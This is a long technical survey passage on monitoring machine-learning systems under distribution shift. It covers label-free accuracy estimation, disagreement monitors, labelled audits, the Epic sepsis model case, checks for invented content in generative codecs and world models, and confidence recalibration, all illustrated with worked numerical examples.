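An encoder trained for one task is supposed to discard whatever that task does not need, so an ordinary change can easily fall within the discarded part. When Roschewitz and colleagues changed the proportion of female patients in sets of chest X-rays, the test on classifier outputs detected less than 5% of the shifts. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that any reduction can hide a shift in this way, but they speculate that it is very unlikely unless someone causes it deliberately, which looks optimistic given the medical results.

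This conflicts with the aim of avoiding alarms about harmless changes. A latent that ignores the road surface prevents an alarm after resurfacing, but if it also ignores the lamp, it hides the fault. The engineer can reduce the risk by running a second, general-purpose encoder at the camera or by sending a few full frames to the control room each day. Both use computing power or bandwidth that the compact latent was meant to save.

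Some failures change neither the frames nor the latents. One is a pure concept shift, such as the new bus bay, which only new labels can reveal. Another is a decoder update that no longer matches the encoder. A record of software versions would catch this mismatch more reliably than a statistical test.

The link can also be unreliable even when a test correctly finds no change. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes systems that regularly encounter situations with too few training examples. If snow is equally rare in training and in operation, for example, there is no change for a test to detect. The paper proposes estimating, before deployment, what share of operation will fall in such situations.

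## Estimating the loss of accuracy with few labels or none

The shift tests in the previous section can raise an alarm when the link's answers are still right, for example after resurfacing. They can also miss changes that make many answers wrong, such as the lamp faults in example 2. Engineers therefore try to estimate accuracy. They usually have many unlabelled live frames and a labelled reference set from a period when the link worked well.

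### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that live inputs alone do not determine a classifier's accuracy. Even an engineer who knows the training distribution and the distribution of live inputs perfectly can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if this knowledge leaves exactly one possible relation Q(y|x) between live inputs and their labels. If two relations are consistent with what the engineer knows, some classifier has a different accuracy under each.

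The detector from the previous section reports "occupied" for 90% of occupied crossings and 5% of empty ones. In training, the crossing was occupied 10% of the time, so 13.5% of reports were "occupied" and 5.5% of all reports were wrong. In operation, the engineer sees only that 22% of reports are "occupied".

Under label shift, the detector is as accurate on each class as before, so the crossing must now be occupied 20% of the time, and the error rate is 6.0%. Under covariate shift, each kind of report is as reliable as before. In training, a third of "occupied" reports and 1.16% of "empty" reports were wrong, so the error rate is 0.22 × 33.3% + 0.78 × 1.16%, or 8.2%. Both explanations fit the live reports exactly. If the relation between inputs and labels can change in any way, the error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

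Garg and colleagues conclude that no method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of shift. An engineer who uses such a method has to identify its assumption and judge whether it is plausible for the street in question.

### Counting low-confidence answers

Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues propose, uses only the classifier's confidence scores. The engineer first runs the classifier on labelled reference frames and finds, say, an error rate of 10%. The engineer then finds the confidence level below which 10% of those frames fall, perhaps 0.70. If 18% of live frames fall below 0.70, the estimated error rate is 18% and the estimated accuracy is 82%.

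Some frames below the threshold can be right, and some above it can be wrong. For example, if 100 of 1,000 reference frames are errors, 60 of the errors might lie below the threshold and 40 above it. The 100 frames below the threshold then include 40 right answers, the same as the number of errors above it. The method assumes that these two numbers remain equal after the shift.

The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. One alternative uses the classifier's mean confidence as the accuracy estimate. The other trains two copies of the classifier with different randomization and uses their disagreement rate as the estimated error rate.

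| Test data | Mean confidence | Two copies | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet photographs, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

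Thresholded confidence gave the most accurate estimates in every row, but it did badly when familiar classes contained subtypes that were missing from training. This could happen at the junction if a new kind of cargo bike counts as a bicycle. An estimate that is off by 18 points on average is too imprecise to show whether accuracy has fallen from 95% to 92%.

The method misses errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. Suppose that a shift makes the decoder erase a pedestrian in a further 100 of every 1,000 frames, and that the classifier predicts an empty crossing with 97% confidence each time. All of these errors are above the threshold, so the estimate stays at 90% while true accuracy drops to 80%. For the classifier in example 2 that always predicts "no fault", the estimate is 100%, although accuracy is 90%.

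Garg and colleagues also study when the balance holds, using a simple model with one reliable cue and one misleading cue. In a version for the junction, a person's outline (or its absence) supports the right answer with a strength u spread evenly between 0 and 10. The crossing signal adds 2 if it agrees with the right answer and subtracts 2 otherwise. The classifier is wrong when the total is negative, and its confidence grows as the total gets further from zero.

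Errors occur only in frames where the signal disagrees, and only in the fifth of those where u is below 2. A fifth of those frames also fall below a threshold at a distance of 1 from zero, the ones where u is between 1 and 3. If the signal breaks and disagrees in half of all frames instead of a tenth, both the error rate and its estimate rise from 2% to 10%. But if fog also weakens the outlines, so that u lies between 0 and 2.5, the error rate is 40% and only 30% of frames fall below the threshold. The estimated accuracy is then 70%, while the true accuracy is 60%.

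### Monitoring by disagreement

If an underspecified training procedure produces equally good models that disagree on live frames, the training data did not determine the right answers for those frames. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) base a monitor called D3M on this idea in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*.

The engineer trains a network whose last layer gives a bell curve of possible scores for each class instead of a single score. The network averages over these curves to produce the deployed answer. The engineer then takes a batch of, say, 50 unlabelled frames from familiar conditions and draws 5,000 alternative sets of answers from the curves. The monitor calculates the rate at which each set differs from the deployed answers and keeps the highest. Repeating this for 1,000 batches gives a range of normal values.

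In operation, the monitor does the same with 50 live frames. It raises an alarm if the result would rank in the top 10% of results from familiar batches. For example, if only a tenth of familiar batches have a highest count of differing answers above 9, a live batch with 14 triggers the alarm. The camera doesn't need to store training data or retrain anything.

The paper's guarantees assume two classes, an unchanging labelling rule and an idealised version of the monitor that searches every classifier with a low enough training error. If none of these classifiers disagrees with the deployed model more in operation than in training, the false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen level. If the highest disagreement rate among them is greater in operation than in training, the monitor detects the shift once it has enough live examples. But one classifier's disagreement rate can rise without exceeding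 the highest rate that another reached in training. The detection rate then stays close to the false-alarm rate, however many examples arrive. A more accurate deployed model makes this less likely.

These guarantees concern disagreement, not error. Under the paper's assumptions, a loss of accuracy always increases some classifier's disagreement with the deployed model. The paper's proof of the converse requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. But disagreement is itself an event, so its probability can't rise by more than that distance, and no real shift can meet the condition. An alarm is therefore evidence that the training data no longer determine the correct answers, but the deployed model's answers may still be right.

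The next table shows how often D3M detected shifts that were known to reduce accuracy.

| Live data | 10 examples | 50 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other places | 38% | 69% | 99% |
| Newly collected CIFAR-10-style photographs | 40% | 74% | 99% |
| Lymph-node images from another hospital | 89% | 99% | 100% |

Detectron, an earlier method that needs the training data and retrains models during operation, detected 82% of the heart disease shifts and 83% of the photograph shifts with 50 examples. D3M's results somewhat overstate its performance, because Nguyen and colleagues counted only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar data and chose the settings partly by how well they detected the shift.

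A larger test used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. When the researchers trained it on older records and tested it on successive half-years up to 2021, its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually mixed in patients over 85. Performance dropped clearly, and D3M and all the other methods detected the change. The death rate was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one, so this shift was probably too large to show which method is best.

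D3M produces its alternative answers by varying only the last layer, so they all depend on the same features. If an earlier layer has discarded the information about the signal lamp, none of the alternatives can use it.

### Separating population changes from pipeline faults

Suppose frames from the junction get darker. If this is because evenings are longer, the engineer can estimate accuracy by giving labelled night frames more weight. But old night frames are the wrong comparison if the exposure setting is wrong, because the camera is then recording the same scenes differently.

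*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem using a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded listening may fall because customers listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because the software fails to match customers to their listening records and enters zeros instead.

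Importance weighting gives more weight to reference customers who resemble the live ones, on the assumption that the population has changed. Optimal transport pairs live records with labelled reference records, on the assumption that only the way data are recorded has changed. The table shows the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms.

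| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The software failed to match records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption held. When both changes occurred, ignoring them gave a better estimate than either method.

Counterfactual model testing reproduces both the pipeline fault and the change in population on labelled reference data. Suppose an engineer finds from the pipeline's logs that 30% of live frames arrive at reduced resolution. The engineer reduces the resolution of a random 30% of the reference frames, then weights all the reference frames to match the live population. The weights use only information that the fault did not affect, such as the time of day. The engineer then runs the model on these frames and compares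 its answers with the known labels.

For example, suppose the model is right on 95% of day frames and 80% of night frames at full resolution, and on 85% and 60% at reduced resolution. The reference set is all at full resolution, and 80% of its frames are from the day. Half of the live frames are from the night, and a fault has reduced the resolution of 30% of both day and night frames. Estimated accuracy therefore falls from 92% to 83%. Repairing the fault would raise it to 87.5%, a gain of 4.5 points. Testing the repair on the old mix of day and night would have suggested a gain of only 3.6 points.

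Leest and colleagues tested the method on real tabular datasets with simulated faults. On twelve benchmark tasks with missing values, its average error in estimating F1 was 0.026, compared with 0.040 for importance weighting and 0.048 for assuming no change. Matching the live population also improved estimates of the gain from a repair for every dataset, type of fault and performance measure they reported.

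In a twelve-week simulation of the streaming service, labels took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, a failure to load customer profiles affected many records, but fixing it would have helped little. Correcting an error in the payment data would have helped more. In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in performance that was present before the researchers added any faults. The share of customers leaving had nearly doubled from the week before. The cause is unknown, but a change in the relation between inputs and labels would produce this kind of miss.

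The experiments assumed that engineers had identified each fault correctly, except for one test in which some faults went unnoticed and the estimates got worse. The approach suits the mismatched versions described earlier because an engineer can easily reproduce the fault by sending stored, labelled frames through the current encoder and decoder, and then count the errors.

### Labelled audits

An audit involves taking a random sample of live cases, finding the right answer for each and counting the model's errors. Garg and colleagues call this the straightforward way to measure accuracy under a shift, but say it is too expensive and slow for many uses. It works for any kind of shift, including concept shift, and it detects errors even when the model is confident in its answers. The estimate still depends on the sample being random, the labels being right and conditions staying the same during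 the audit.

Suppose accuracy used to be 95% and the engineer wants to detect a fall to 92%. For 5% false alarms and a 90% chance of detecting the fall, the number of labels is

n = [ (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²,

where p₀ = 0.95 and p₁ = 0.92. This gives about 554. The formula treats the old accuracy as known exactly. If it comes from an earlier audit of the same size, each audit needs about 1,155 labels.

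Small groups are much harder to check. If the same fall affects only frames with cyclists, which make up 1% of the total, an auditor has to draw about 55,400 frames at random to get 554 with cyclists. An auditor who doesn't record which frames contain cyclists has to detect the fall in overall accuracy, where it is only 0.03 points, and that takes about 4.5 million labels.

Sampling cyclists on purpose brings the number back to 554, but the engineer must not choose them from the decoder's output. If the decoder erases some cyclists, a search of the reconstructed frames will miss them, and those are the errors the audit is meant to find. The camera has to select the frames from its originals, or use independent information such as a sensor in the cycle lane. It also has to keep the selected originals, because the auditor cannot tell from a reconstructed frame that a cyclist was erased.

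At 20 labels a day, 554 labels take four weeks. A sequential test can finish sooner because it checks the result after every label. Nguyen and colleagues mention one by Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) that is designed to detect harmful shifts and needs the true labels, though these can arrive late. Such a test could use the betting method from the previous section. The gambler multiplies the wealth by 1.6 for each wrong answer and by 0.968 for each right one. At an error rate of 5%, these factors average 1, so the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. At an error rate of 8%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 400 labels on average.

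Methods that need no labels can help the engineer decide which data to label. If thresholded confidence drops on night frames, for example, the engineer can label more night frames that week. The engineer should still keep labeling a small random sample, because the model may make confident errors that no monitor flags.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the health-records company Epic Systems released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked its predictions against the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays. The stays took place between December 2018 and October 2019, according to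 HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The Epic Sepsis Model's AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Guessing gives 0.5. Jercich adds in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and frequently raised false alarms.

Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, a definition the researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The two sides were therefore measuring accuracy against different labels. Thresholded confidence could not have settled the dispute, because it estimates accuracy under whatever definition the reference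 labels use. If the threshold had been set with Epic's labels, the method would have estimated agreement with billing codes.

It is also unclear how much of the gap came from distribution shift. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model's limited ability to generalise may have contributed, along with the labels and its use of antibiotics as a predictor. An antibiotic order often means a doctor already suspects an infection, so a warning based on it may come too late to help. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the original model in external studies.

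In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust using their own past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. The 2026 study tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. This time, Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were close to the independent results.

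The new version still raised many false alarms. With the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The study left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases because they began within the first hour, before a blood count was available, when Epic considers the scores unreliable. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results do not show how well it works without that adjustment.

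The score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases than intended, and it would have needed its own labels to find out how many. Those labels could also overstate the model's accuracy, because the study counted sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alarm may prompt those orders.

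## Checking single outputs for invented or altered content

An operator who knows that accuracy is estimated at 92% still can't tell whether the picture on the screen is one of the wrong 8%. Judging a single output requires something to compare it with. The sender has the original frame, but the receiver has only the latent that arrived, its own models and, in some systems, raw measurements.

### Checks by the sender

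The camera can decode its own latent before transmitting and compare the result with the original frame. In example 2, the decoder always draws an average signal lamp, so a fault shifts the difference between the original and the reconstruction by 0.5, or 2.5 times the lamp's normal standard deviation.

The camera gets this clear signal only if it compares the lamps separately. Suppose the channel has an SNR of 4, so overall brightness has a mean squared error of 0.8. The total squared error then averages 0.84 on normal frames, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. A fault adds 0.25, far too little to stand out in a single frame.

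The comparison therefore needs a measure of meaning. Lu and colleagues argue that codecs built on large generative models need tests of semantic fidelity as well as the usual scores for pixel accuracy and realism. An early example, *Learning based Facial Image Compression with Semantic Fidelity Metric* (2018), replaced PSNR with the accuracy of a program that decides whether two pictures show the same person. The junction camera could similarly compare pedestrian counts in the original and the reconstruction. This check would still miss any change that the counting program misses, just as ChatGPT missed the switched-off watch in Hofer and Böhme's trial.

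The main drawback is that the sender must run the decoder. *Image Compression with Encoder-Decoder Matched Semantic Segmentation* (2021) provides a precedent, in which both ends divide the picture into labelled regions in the same way, so the sender need not transmit the labels. But many links keep the sender simple on purpose. Nguyen and colleagues' survey of satellite and aerial links describes designs that leave the heavy computation to the ground because satellites have little power to spare. A sender-side check would move some of that computation back to the satellite.

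The sender also has to simulate the receiver accurately. A theorem about watermarks in *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) suggests what this requires. Someone who has the marked source can match the success rate of any decoder at the receiving end if they know how the channel transforms the source and can generate noise with the right distribution, and if that noise is independent of the source and message. By analogy, a camera could estimate how often a pedestrian would disappear in transmission, but it could not detect whether a burst of noise had just erased one. It would also miss an error caused by a different decoder version in the control room.

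In *Joint Source-Channel-Check Coding with HARQ for Reliable Semantic Communications* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the sender adds a short check codeword, which the receiver uses both to improve the picture and to estimate its perceptual quality. A learned rule then decides whether to request a retransmission. Compared with existing retransmission schemes, this method reduced the probability of unacceptable quality by 37.45%. However, the sender computes the codeword from the encoder's features instead of the image, so if the encoder has dropped the lamp, the codeword contains no information about it either.

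### The round trip at the receiver

The receiver can decode a latent, re-encode the result and measure how far the latent has moved. For a received latent ẑ, encoder f and decoder g, the round-trip residual is

r = ‖ẑ − f(g(ẑ))‖.

Suppose the training set had two street layouts, with latents 0 and 1, and the decoder always draws the layout with the nearer latent. The encoder maps an unfamiliar street to 0.4. The decoder draws the first layout, which re-encodes to 0, so the residual is 0.4 and the receiver can raise an alarm. If the encoder had mapped the unfamiliar street to 0, the decoder would have drawn the same wrong layout, but the residual would have been 0.

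Some codecs have a large residual even on familiar inputs. O'Reilly, Seetharaman and colleagues found in *Code Drift* (2024) that some neural audio codecs degraded sound significantly after as few as three encodings, while others were more stable. An engineer therefore must set the alarm threshold separately for each codec.

Han and colleagues compared six receiver-side checks on their text link, using an encoder and decoder saved one training pass apart. Each check gave a score from 0 to 1, with scores below 0.85 triggering a retransmission. At every SNR from −9 to 9 dB, the round-trip check on latents triggered the maximum number of retransmissions. Another check, which compared sentences decoded repeatedly from the same latent, never triggered any. Repeated decoding probably gave the same sentence because the decoder always output the most probable word.

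A threshold of 0.85 is not equally strict for every check, so the researchers also varied the threshold at 0 dB. The round-trip check was useful over the widest range of thresholds. They measured the quality of the final sentences and the number of transmissions, but not how many wrong sentences each check caught.

### The world-model study

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (June 2026), Hansen and Wang tested the round-trip residual on a world model, which predicts how a scene will change in response to actions. They introduced MMBench2, a dataset with 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot control, mazes and arcade games. The dataset includes every action and the simulators themselves, so the researchers could check predictions against what really happened. They used 200 tasks for the main training and held out ten.

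The model has 350 million parameters. Its encoder turns each frame into a latent, a dynamics model predicts the next latent from the earlier ones and the chosen action, and a decoder turns the predicted latent into a frame. The encoder and decoder can introduce errors before the dynamics model predicts anything. Given an unseen maze, they might put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from training. Every later prediction then starts from the wrong maze. Reconstructions had a PSNR of 38.3 dB on ten familiar tasks and 17.3 dB on ten new ones, so the squared error was about 120 times as large on the new tasks.

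The dynamics model can fail in two other ways. It may ignore the action and predict the same plausible-looking future whatever the player does. It may also predict something impossible, such as a Pong ball jumping back into play after a point.

The researchers tested three warning signals, none of which needs labels or extra training. The first is the round-trip residual of the predicted latent. The second is flow instability. The dynamics model refines each prediction in several steps, and flow instability measures how much the estimate still moves in the later ones. The third, inter-seed variance, measures how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise. Busy scenes raise all three signals, so the researchers divided each by the amount of motion.

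On about 9,000 held-out 24-frame sequences, all three signals had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with the prediction error. The researchers measured this error by comparing each prediction with a simple baseline that repeats the last known frame. The table gives AUROC values, aggregated by task, for detecting two kinds of failure.

| Signal | Model ignores actions | Prediction no better than a frozen frame |
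|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |

The amount of motion alone detected the second failure slightly better than the round-trip residual did. This may be because a frozen frame is hard to beat when little moves, and dividing by motion raises the warning signals in those same scenes. Some of the signals' apparent success may therefore come from how the study measured error. The residual had a clearer advantage in detecting ignored actions.

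All of these sequences came from the 200 training tasks, so the figures do not measure how well the signals detect errors in unfamiliar scenes. The residual did respond to the new tasks, averaging 3.86 on them before the researchers retrained the model on them and about 1 afterward.

Hansen and Wang attribute the failures mainly to gaps in the training data. They tested two remedies. The first was to sample every task equally often, because tasks with long episodes had dominated training. This improved reconstructions by 0.44 dB and predictions by 0.88 dB on the training tasks. Training the encoder and decoder for the same extra time with the old sampling changed reconstructions by only −0.01 dB, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. Equal sampling did not improve reconstructions on the new tasks.

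The second remedy was to collect 50 episodes of each new task and retrain the whole model. The next table compares ways of choosing the actions in those episodes. The task score measures how well the model plans, from 0 to 1.

| Source of the new episodes | Reconstruction PSNR | Residual | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new episodes | 17.21 dB | 3.77 | 0.276 |
| Random actions | 35.81 dB | 1.20 | 0.228 |
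| Actions chosen for a high residual | 36.05 dB | 1.14 | 0.325 |
| Trained expert programs | 35.86 dB | 1.13 | 0.362 |
| Human players | 37.11 dB | 1.00 | 0.362 |
| All sources together | 37.91 dB | 0.98 | 0.390 |

Using the residual to choose which data to collect gave about 90% of the score obtained with expert or human data. Random actions improved the reconstructions almost as much but lowered the task score, so better reconstructions did not guarantee better planning. With only three episodes per task, small differences in score are uncertain.

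Broader training data can also prevent much of the damage. Wan 2.1, a general-purpose encoder-decoder pair trained on far more data, reached 36.6 dB on the new tasks without retraining. Hansen and Wang say it is unknown whether their results extend to much larger models or real robots.

### Invented content that passes the round trip

In example 2, the encoder keeps only brightness, so re-encoding the decoder's picture returns exactly the latent that arrived. The round-trip residual is therefore zero for every frame, whether or not the lamp works, but the sender's comparison can detect the fault.

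*Idempotence and Perceptual Image Compression* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. Suppose the encoder always gives the same code for the same image, and an ideal generative decoder picks its output at random from the natural images that share the received code, each with its correct probability. Every output then re-encodes to that code. If an image of a crossing with a pedestrian shares a code with an image of the same crossing without one, the decoder may output either, and both pass the check.

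The fewer bits the link sends, the more images share each code. *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a decoder receives no bits and draws realistic images unrelated to the source. Its round-trip residual would still be zero, because every image has the same empty code.

Trained decoders only approximate this ideal, but a designer can force a perfect round trip. Haim and Shocher (2026), in *Your Codec, Your Generator*, adjust each decoded image until it re-encodes to the code that arrived. This stops the image from degrading under repeated compression, and PSNR did not drift over 50 rounds. In one test on photographs of faces, a generative model added detail without changing the code. The Fréchet inception distance, where lower is more realistic, fell from 63.50 to 7.40, while PSNR dropped by about 2 dB. Both versions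 had the same code, so a round-trip check could not have identified the less accurate one.

### Disagreement between outputs

The previous section used disagreement between models to judge accuracy over many frames, but disagreement between repeated decodings can also expose uncertainty about one frame. The decoder described earlier draws a pedestrian in one picture out of ten when the latent is ambiguous. Five random decodings of the same latent disagree about the pedestrian 41% of the time, and 20 disagree 88% of the time.

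If a shift makes pedestrians more common, the decoder still follows the old frequencies, so the rate of disagreement stays the same and most outputs still show an empty crossing.

An error that a model makes every time produces no disagreement between its outputs. *Optimally Bridging Semantics and Data* (2026) defines a semantic hallucination rate that is zero whenever the source completely determines the reconstruction. By that definition, if a scanner always turned a particular 6 into an 8, the error would not count as a hallucination. Comparing separately trained models helps if they make different mistakes, but two models trained without snowy images may both miss the same pedestrian in a snowy frame.

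For text, the receiver has to separate differences in meaning from differences in wording. Semantic entropy does this by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and calculating

H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. Suppose a model answers a question about the crossing ten times. Six answers say in various ways that someone is crossing, three say that the crossing is empty and one mentions a cyclist. The entropy is 0.90 nats. If all ten answers say that the crossing is empty, the entropy is zero, even if they are all wrong.

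*VIHD* (2026) adapts the method to questions about medical images. It samples one set of answers normally and another with parts of the visual input masked, and combines the two before calculating the entropy.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets. Some detectors need only the text, others need word probabilities, and others need the model's internal activations. More access raised the best achievable performance, but detectors with more access did not reliably perform better. Results also varied with the task and the language model, so a published figure may not apply to a new use.

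Generating several answers takes a lot of compute, especially when each requires long reasoning. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) instead score a single answer by how close the model came to choosing different words. On common-sense questions, their better score had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for a standard measure based on word probabilities. They also warn that detectors trained to recognise hallucinations can be sensitive to distribution shift.

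*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) tests whether the uncertainty of each word in a new text fits a reference built from faithful texts. The test could give false alarms after a harmless shift, because a faithful text on a new subject may also have an unusual pattern of uncertainty.

Tests under an actual shift mostly measure whether a detector recognises an unfamiliar input, which is easier to label than a wrong output. Almansour and Tonguz, and also Javid and colleagues, tested the single-image detectors described earlier, which flag unfamiliar inputs. Both studies reported weak results on at least some images. A flag indicates that the input is unusual, but the output may still be right.

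### Data consistency in MRI

An MRI receiver has real measurements to compare with its output. It can calculate what the scanner would have measured from the reconstructed image x and compare the result with the actual measurements y. If A is the measurement process, the mismatch is y − Ax. Haim and Shocher give the standard formula for the smallest correction that removes it,

x′ = x + A⁺(y − Ax),

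where A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A, which converts the mismatch back into a change in the image.

The correction may remove only part of an error, as the earlier row of four pixels shows. The scanner measured the sum of all the pixels and the sum of the odd positions minus the sum of the even ones. Suppose the true row is (5, 5, 5, 5), which gives 20 and 0, but the decoder adds a bright spot and outputs (5, 5, 5, 6). That output gives 21 and −1, so the check detects the error. The correction changes the row to (5, 4.5, 5, 5.5), which matches both measurements exactly, but half of the false bright spot remains and the second pixel is now too dark.

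The check covers only what the scanner measured. If the scanner uses one receiver coil and measures a quarter of the image's frequencies, the other three quarters can be wrong without causing a mismatch. If the software applies the correction as its last step, every image passes, so the check provides no evidence about the unmeasured frequencies.

One solution is to withhold some measurements from the decoder and use them only to check its output. In the earlier case of a real lesion, the true row was (6, 5, 4, 5) and the decoder produced (5, 5, 5, 5). A withheld measurement of the first pixel minus the third would be 2, while the decoder's image gives 0. This check requires a longer scan or leaves fewer measurements for the reconstruction.

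### What to do after a flag

The simplest response is to abstain, for instance by showing the operator a warning in place of the picture. How often the warning is justified depends on how common faults are. The lamp threshold from example 2 catches 89% of faults and flags 11% of normal frames. About half of the flags are correct when a tenth of frames have a fault, but only about one in 120 is correct when one frame in a thousand has a fault. In the second case, operators will probably learn to ignore the warning.

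A language model can pass the question to a stronger system instead. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to make this decision before answering. On mathematics problems, one model's decisions had an F1 score of 0.80, averaged over the two choices, compared with 0.78 for simple agreement and 0.75 for semantic entropy, which both needed five complete answers. The researchers report that the skill transferred to unfamiliar domains and datasets. But in the mathematics tests, they counted a problem as within the model's ability if any one of five attempts was right, so a decision to answer does not mean the next answer will be correct.

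The receiver can also ask for more data. *Semantic Communications* (2026) lists a clarification, selected features or a higher-quality version as possible replies, and notes that feedback adds communication and processing overhead. For satellite links, Nguyen and colleagues give one-way delays that can reach minutes and contact windows of only 5 to 15 minutes, so the reply may come too late.

The request also needs a suitable trigger. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) describes a design that replaces the usual checksum with a network that detects semantic similarity. In *Semantic HARQ for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), the receiver accepts a sentence if a discriminator judges it to be normal. This checks the sentence's form, so a fluent sentence with the wrong street name could pass. If the sentence fails, the transmitter sends the same content again,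 which cannot correct a consistent error, as explained earlier. In Han and colleagues' tests with mismatched versions, sending a freshly sampled latent each time and combining the results did improve the text.

Finally, the link can fall back to a conventional codec. *Generative Communications* (2026) describes a transmitter that sends full-resolution data when the network has enough capacity, which avoids generative reconstruction. Suppose a conventional picture takes 20 times as much capacity as a latent. If the lamp check flags 18% of frames, the link needs about 4.7 times its normal capacity on average. If fog triggers a flag on every frame, the link needs 21 times its normal capacity, and nearby cameras in the same fog may need extra capacity at the same time. A weak signal could also make the conventional codec fail abruptly, but the operator would at least notice.

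Li and colleagues' check codeword and Han and colleagues' text link combine a check with retransmission, but neither adds a conventional fallback. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed satellite and aerial literature and found separate studies of uncertainty estimates, consistency checks and fallback to bit-level transmission, but none that combined all three and evaluated them together.

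## Recalibrating confidence after a shift

Suppose the link shows a warning whenever its confidence is below 90%. The rule works as intended only if answers with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. A shift can break this agreement, and recalibration is meant to restore it. The methods below adjust only the reported confidence, not the model's weights.

### Calibration error

The usual measure sorts answers into buckets by confidence and compares each bucket's average confidence with its accuracy. For N answers in total and |B_s| in bucket s, the expected calibration error is

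ECE = Σ_s (|B_s|/N) × |accuracy(B_s) − confidence(B_s)|.

For example, suppose 600 frames have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 93%, while another 400 have an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%. The error is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.052.

A model can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. If 90% of frames show an empty crossing, a model that answers "empty, 90%" for every frame has a calibration error of zero. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) therefore also reports the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened, which penalises uninformative answers too.

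The measured calibration error also depends on the choice of buckets, and *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns that it can be substantially biased. If a bucket holds 50 answers and the model's true accuracy there is 80%, the measured accuracy is off by about 4.5 points on average, so even a perfectly calibrated model appears miscalibrated.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's scores f_k by a single number T before turning them into probabilities:

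confidence in class k = e^(f_k/T) / Σ_j e^(f_j/T).

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. The engineer chooses the T that makes the correct labels of a held-out set most probable. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. With two classes whose scores differ by 4, confidence is 98% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 2. The top class stays the same, so accuracy does too. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that temperature scaling was the simplest of the methods tested and often the most effective.

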